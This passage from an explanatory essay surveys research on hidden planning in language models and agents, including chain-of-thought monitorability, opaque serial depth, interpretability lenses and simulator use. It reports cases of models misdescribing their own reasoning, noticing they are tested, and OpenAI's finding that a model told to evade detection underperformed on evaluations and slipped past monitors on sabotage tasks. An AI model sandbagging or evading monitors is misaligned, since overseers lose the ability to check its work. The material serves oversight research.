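A probe at the first step can also mislead, because the actor is about to choose an imaginary move. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) gives an example from language models. A probe for the final answer did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, but was 85.7% accurate one token before. The probe may have detected what the model was about to write rather than an earlier decision.

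In Thinker, a probe trained to detect the real move could instead be detecting the first imaginary move, since the agent often imagines the move it later plays. The experimenter would have to test the probe on stages where the two differ, for example where the agent first imagines "up" but finally plays "right". If the probe still predicted "right", the experimenter would then alter the activations it reads and see whether the rollouts or the real move changed.

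Such tests take much more work than watching rollouts. They require access to the agent's activations, and experimenters have to repeat much of the work for every new agent, because separately trained networks may represent the same plan in different ways.

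## Does the same problem arise for language models that reason in visible text?

Yes, but a standard language model has less capacity for hidden planning than an agent like Thinker. Experiments show that language models sometimes choose their words well in advance of writing them, and that they can misdescribe how they reached an answer. However, the computation behind each word is short, so a model that has to plan many steps ahead needs to write some of those steps down.

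### Written reasoning as a workspace

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. They produce each token in one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers, and the token becomes part of the input to the next pass. The text therefore does much of what an imagination workspace does, because it stores intermediate steps that a person can read and that later steps can build on.

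The main difference is that a language model has no separate world model. When Thinker imagines a push, a network trained on real moves predicts the next board. When a language model writes "pushing the left box will block the corridor", the prediction comes from the same network that will choose the move. The sentence could also be a guess, or a justification for a move the network has already chosen, rather than a prediction.

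Language models also have a large direct path through which information can influence an action without appearing in the text, because each forward pass can use activations from earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They built a replacement for parts of the network out of features, which are components that often correspond to concepts a person can name. They used this replacement to work out which features influenced which, then tested their findings by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

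In a simple case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" without writing "Texas", but features for Texas were active while it computed the answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The poetry experiment is closer to planning. The model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead, with different words before the rhyme. They also added features for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

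This result meets two parts of Bush and colleagues' test, because the model represents future words and those representations influence what it writes. It is weaker evidence of evaluation. Two candidate words were active at once, but the experiment doesn't show that the model compared the lines they would lead to.

The finding may not hold for every poem or every model. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ma and Rui's patching at the line break had a strong effect in only one of their models. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the plan?* that they could change the rhyme in many models by steering (adding a vector to the activations). These results are compatible if models store the rhyme information in different places.

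Lindsey and colleagues also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features computed an approximate sum, near 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

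The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the text did not affect the calculation. The example is good evidence that a model's description of its own methods can be wrong, but weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes first and then uses.

### How many steps fit into one pass

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far ahead language models can plan without writing anything down. They gave the model a graph with several branches of equal length leading from a starting node, and a target at the end of one branch. The model had to name the first node on the path to the target.

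All the branches look alike from the starting point, so nothing there shows which one is right. A model has to follow the connections between the start and the target, and longer branches require more steps. With three branches, guessing is right a third of the time. The researchers counted a model as able to plan at a given length if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, which is a generous criterion.

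| Model | Preparation | Longest branch without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers | Trained from scratch on the task | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on the task | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Larger models handled graphs with more branches much better than small ones did, but could solve paths only a few steps longer. Models trained to write out the path from the target back to the start solved 20-step graphs, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

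The limit seems to come partly from training. Models trained on five-step graphs could handle up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. In this task, a network gets useful feedback only when its whole chain of steps is correct, so it may never learn the method for a long branch. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of short and long problems.

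Written reasoning can even help a network learn to reason without writing. The small transformer first learned the method in writing, and the researchers then gradually compressed the written steps into its activations. Afterward, it solved six-step graphs with two branches perfectly without writing out any steps. Without this training, it had managed only three steps. As with AlphaZero's search, distillation had moved readable planning into the network, where people could no longer read it. The gain did not fully carry over to more complex graphs.

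Seven steps is the best figure here for silent planning, but it may be out of date for the newest systems, because GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026 and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The figure also comes from a task with no useful shortcuts. In ordinary tasks, a model could combine a few steps of planning with good heuristics.

### Why hard tasks should leave a trace in the text

The best argument for reading a model's reasoning is that the model cannot do hard tasks without writing it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the structure of the transformer. Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the model can send a result from the top layer back to the bottom for further work only by writing a token. A computation with enough steps that depend on one another must therefore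 pass through the text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They defined opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of basic operations between two points that an observer can read. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a network can add two pairs at once and then add the results.

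For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, they calculated that the depth is at most

4370 + 8 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length, log₂ T is 15 and the depth is 4,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to what the model can do in one pass. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can link 1,000 passes together, for a chain of up to about 4.5 million operations. Each link in that chain goes through a token that a person can read.

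Theoretical results suggest that the limit matters for planning in particular. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, no computation of low depth can solve every planning problem in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning tasks. The difference between 7 silent steps and 20 written ones is consistent with this, though training probably causes part of it.

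If a task needs a long enough chain of steps, even a model that is dishonest or not inclined to explain itself has to write some of them down or fail. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful to its actual reasoning when the model needs the written reasoning to do the task. Someone who worries mainly about long and complicated plans therefore has good reason to read the text.

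No argument this strong applies to Thinker or the DRC, because their recurrent networks can continue a hidden computation from one step to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the opaque depth of a standard transformer grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the size of the activations. With recurrent layers, it grows in proportion to (L + T) log D, so every additional token lengthens the hidden computation.

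### What the argument leaves out

An important decision, such as which of two boxes to move first, might take fewer than seven steps. A model could make that choice without writing about it, then write a long, accurate plan for carrying it out. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained probes that sometimes predicted a model's decision to use a tool before it had written any reasoning, which suggests that models do make some choices this early.

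Low depth also doesn't limit how much a network can do in parallel. The DRC extended several box routes during the same tick, and a language model might likewise evaluate many short possibilities in one forward pass.

The argument also requires that the text stay readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and looking at what training rewarded. Training on human writing favours readable text, while training on difficult problems rewards any text that helps to solve them. They think training on human writing still has more influence, but that this could change if developers greatly expand training on difficult problems.

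New architectures could weaken the argument further. DiffusionGemma produces text by revising it over many steps instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its opaque serial depth at 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate versions count as readable to people, but 28.6 times if they don't. The model can therefore look almost as transparent as a standard one or far less so.

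*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a related measure that can be calculated before training from a model's architecture, training recipe and planned use. In open-weight models, it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. The measure describes how much hidden serial computation a model could do, so ordinary distillation and reinforcement learning don't affect it. The graph experiments show that training can still change how much of that capacity a model uses.

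The slow growth may not continue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped transformers in its model GPT-6 Astra. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly within a pass, much like a DRC runs several ticks before each move. According to Fortune, several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

### OpenAI's finding that monitorability fell

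Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on certain sabotage tasks.

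OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides a second line of reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

That would fit the argument from necessity, since easy tasks are the ones a model can do without the text. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", not just short ones. This does not refute the argument, because a model may produce a long output for a task that didn't require one. Still, a text can include every step needed to solve a problem and omit what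 an overseer most wants to know, such as why the model is solving it.

The argument from necessity gives a reason to expect long computations to appear in the text. People sometimes conclude from it that nothing else in the agent plans, but that would be true only if every short computation appeared in the text too.

### Reading words that a model has not written

Some of the reasoning that never reaches the text may still be readable by other means. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the network's final layer, at the current token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The lens then turns an activation vector h into a score for each word in the model's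 vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are the ones h would tend to make the model write at some point, averaged over many contexts. The method refines the logit lens that Sandmann and colleagues used on Leela by accounting for differences in how layers represent information.

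In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when the model had apparently detected that it was being tested.

Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the representations that the lens picks out. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain. Unlike Thinker's workspace, the J-space consists of activations, and a person needs the lens to read it. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

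If silent planning also depends on the J-space, an overseer could use the lens to detect some of it. Unlike an ordinary probe, the lens does not require choosing a concept in advance. But it produces a list of words rather than a plan, so "rabbit" and "habit" could both appear without showing which one the model preferred or why. The lens also covers mainly single-token concepts, gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and captures the J-space only approximately.

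### Language-model agents that can call a simulator

Developers can also give a language model a separate world model to use as a tool. Such an agent could plan in the world model's rollouts, in its written reasoning or in its activations.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* tested nine models that process both images and text. In four interactive tasks, including Sokoban, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real. The simulator was therefore always accurate, and any difficulty lay in how the agents used it. The results for five of the models, averaged over the four tasks, show how little it helped:

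| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to the simulator, one did the same and two did slightly better. Agents misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts. Success tended to be lower when agents called the simulator more often, probably because agents that were already confused kept running simulations. Requiring every agent to simulate before acting lowered performance further. These models are older, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

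The study also found that agents often used the simulator to confirm a single guess rather than to compare alternatives. This was clearest in a second set of tasks, where agents answered questions about images and used a video generator as the world model. The pattern is the same as in the example where all of Thinker's rollouts moved the left box.

#### What an unused simulator shows

An agent that decides without using its simulator may have planned inside its network, but it may also have reasoned in its visible text, followed a heuristic or guessed.

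GPT-5 answered 68% of the image questions correctly without calling the world model for any of them. Many of these questions are about where objects are in relation to one another, and a model may be able to answer them without considering any sequence of actions. In Sokoban, GPT-5 used the simulator in only 14% of levels, but it also solved only 14% of levels. Because it failed most of them, there is little reason to credit its network with hidden planning there.

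The evidence would be stronger if an agent solved a task that requires planning, such as the branching graphs, without using the simulator or written reasoning.

#### Training an agent to look ahead

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with simulated futures in *Imagine-then-Plan*. Their world model is itself a language model, trained to predict the result of an action in words. At each step, the agent chooses how many moves to imagine, from zero up to a fixed maximum. It then runs one rollout of that length and uses the result to choose its real action.

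They tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. One version used no extra training and only told the agent to reflect on the rollout before acting. With the language model Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded in 36% of tasks, compared with 14% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 28% for tree search with the language model as its own simulator. The poor results in the earlier study may therefore be partly due to how its agents received and used the simulations, though the tasks also differed.

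A trained version succeeded in 85% of the tasks. To teach the agent when to look ahead, Liu and colleagues started from expert demonstrations and calculated, for every step, the number of imagined moves k that maximizes

log p(a* | s, τₖ) − λk

Here a* is the expert's action, s is the current situation, τₖ is a rollout of k moves, and λ is the penalty for each imagined move. Suppose the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 0.61 without a rollout and 0.82 after imagining two moves. The logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.5 and −0.2. If λ is 0.05, imagining two moves scores −0.3, which is better than −0.5, so the agent learns to look ahead. Raising λ to 0.2 lowers that score to −0.6, and the agent learns to act at once. Later reinforcement learning also subtracts a penalty for each imagined move.

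The agent learns to leave its workspace empty when its network already favours the right action strongly enough. The network may favour that action because it has copied an expert in similar situations or because it has planned in its activations.

Explicit rollouts can add little benefit after training. Liu and colleagues compared an agent trained to look ahead by consulting a world model with a competing method that teaches the policy the environment's dynamics. The competing method succeeded in 83% of ALFWorld tasks, about two percentage points below the look-ahead agent. A policy that has learned the dynamics has some of what it would need to predict consequences internally.
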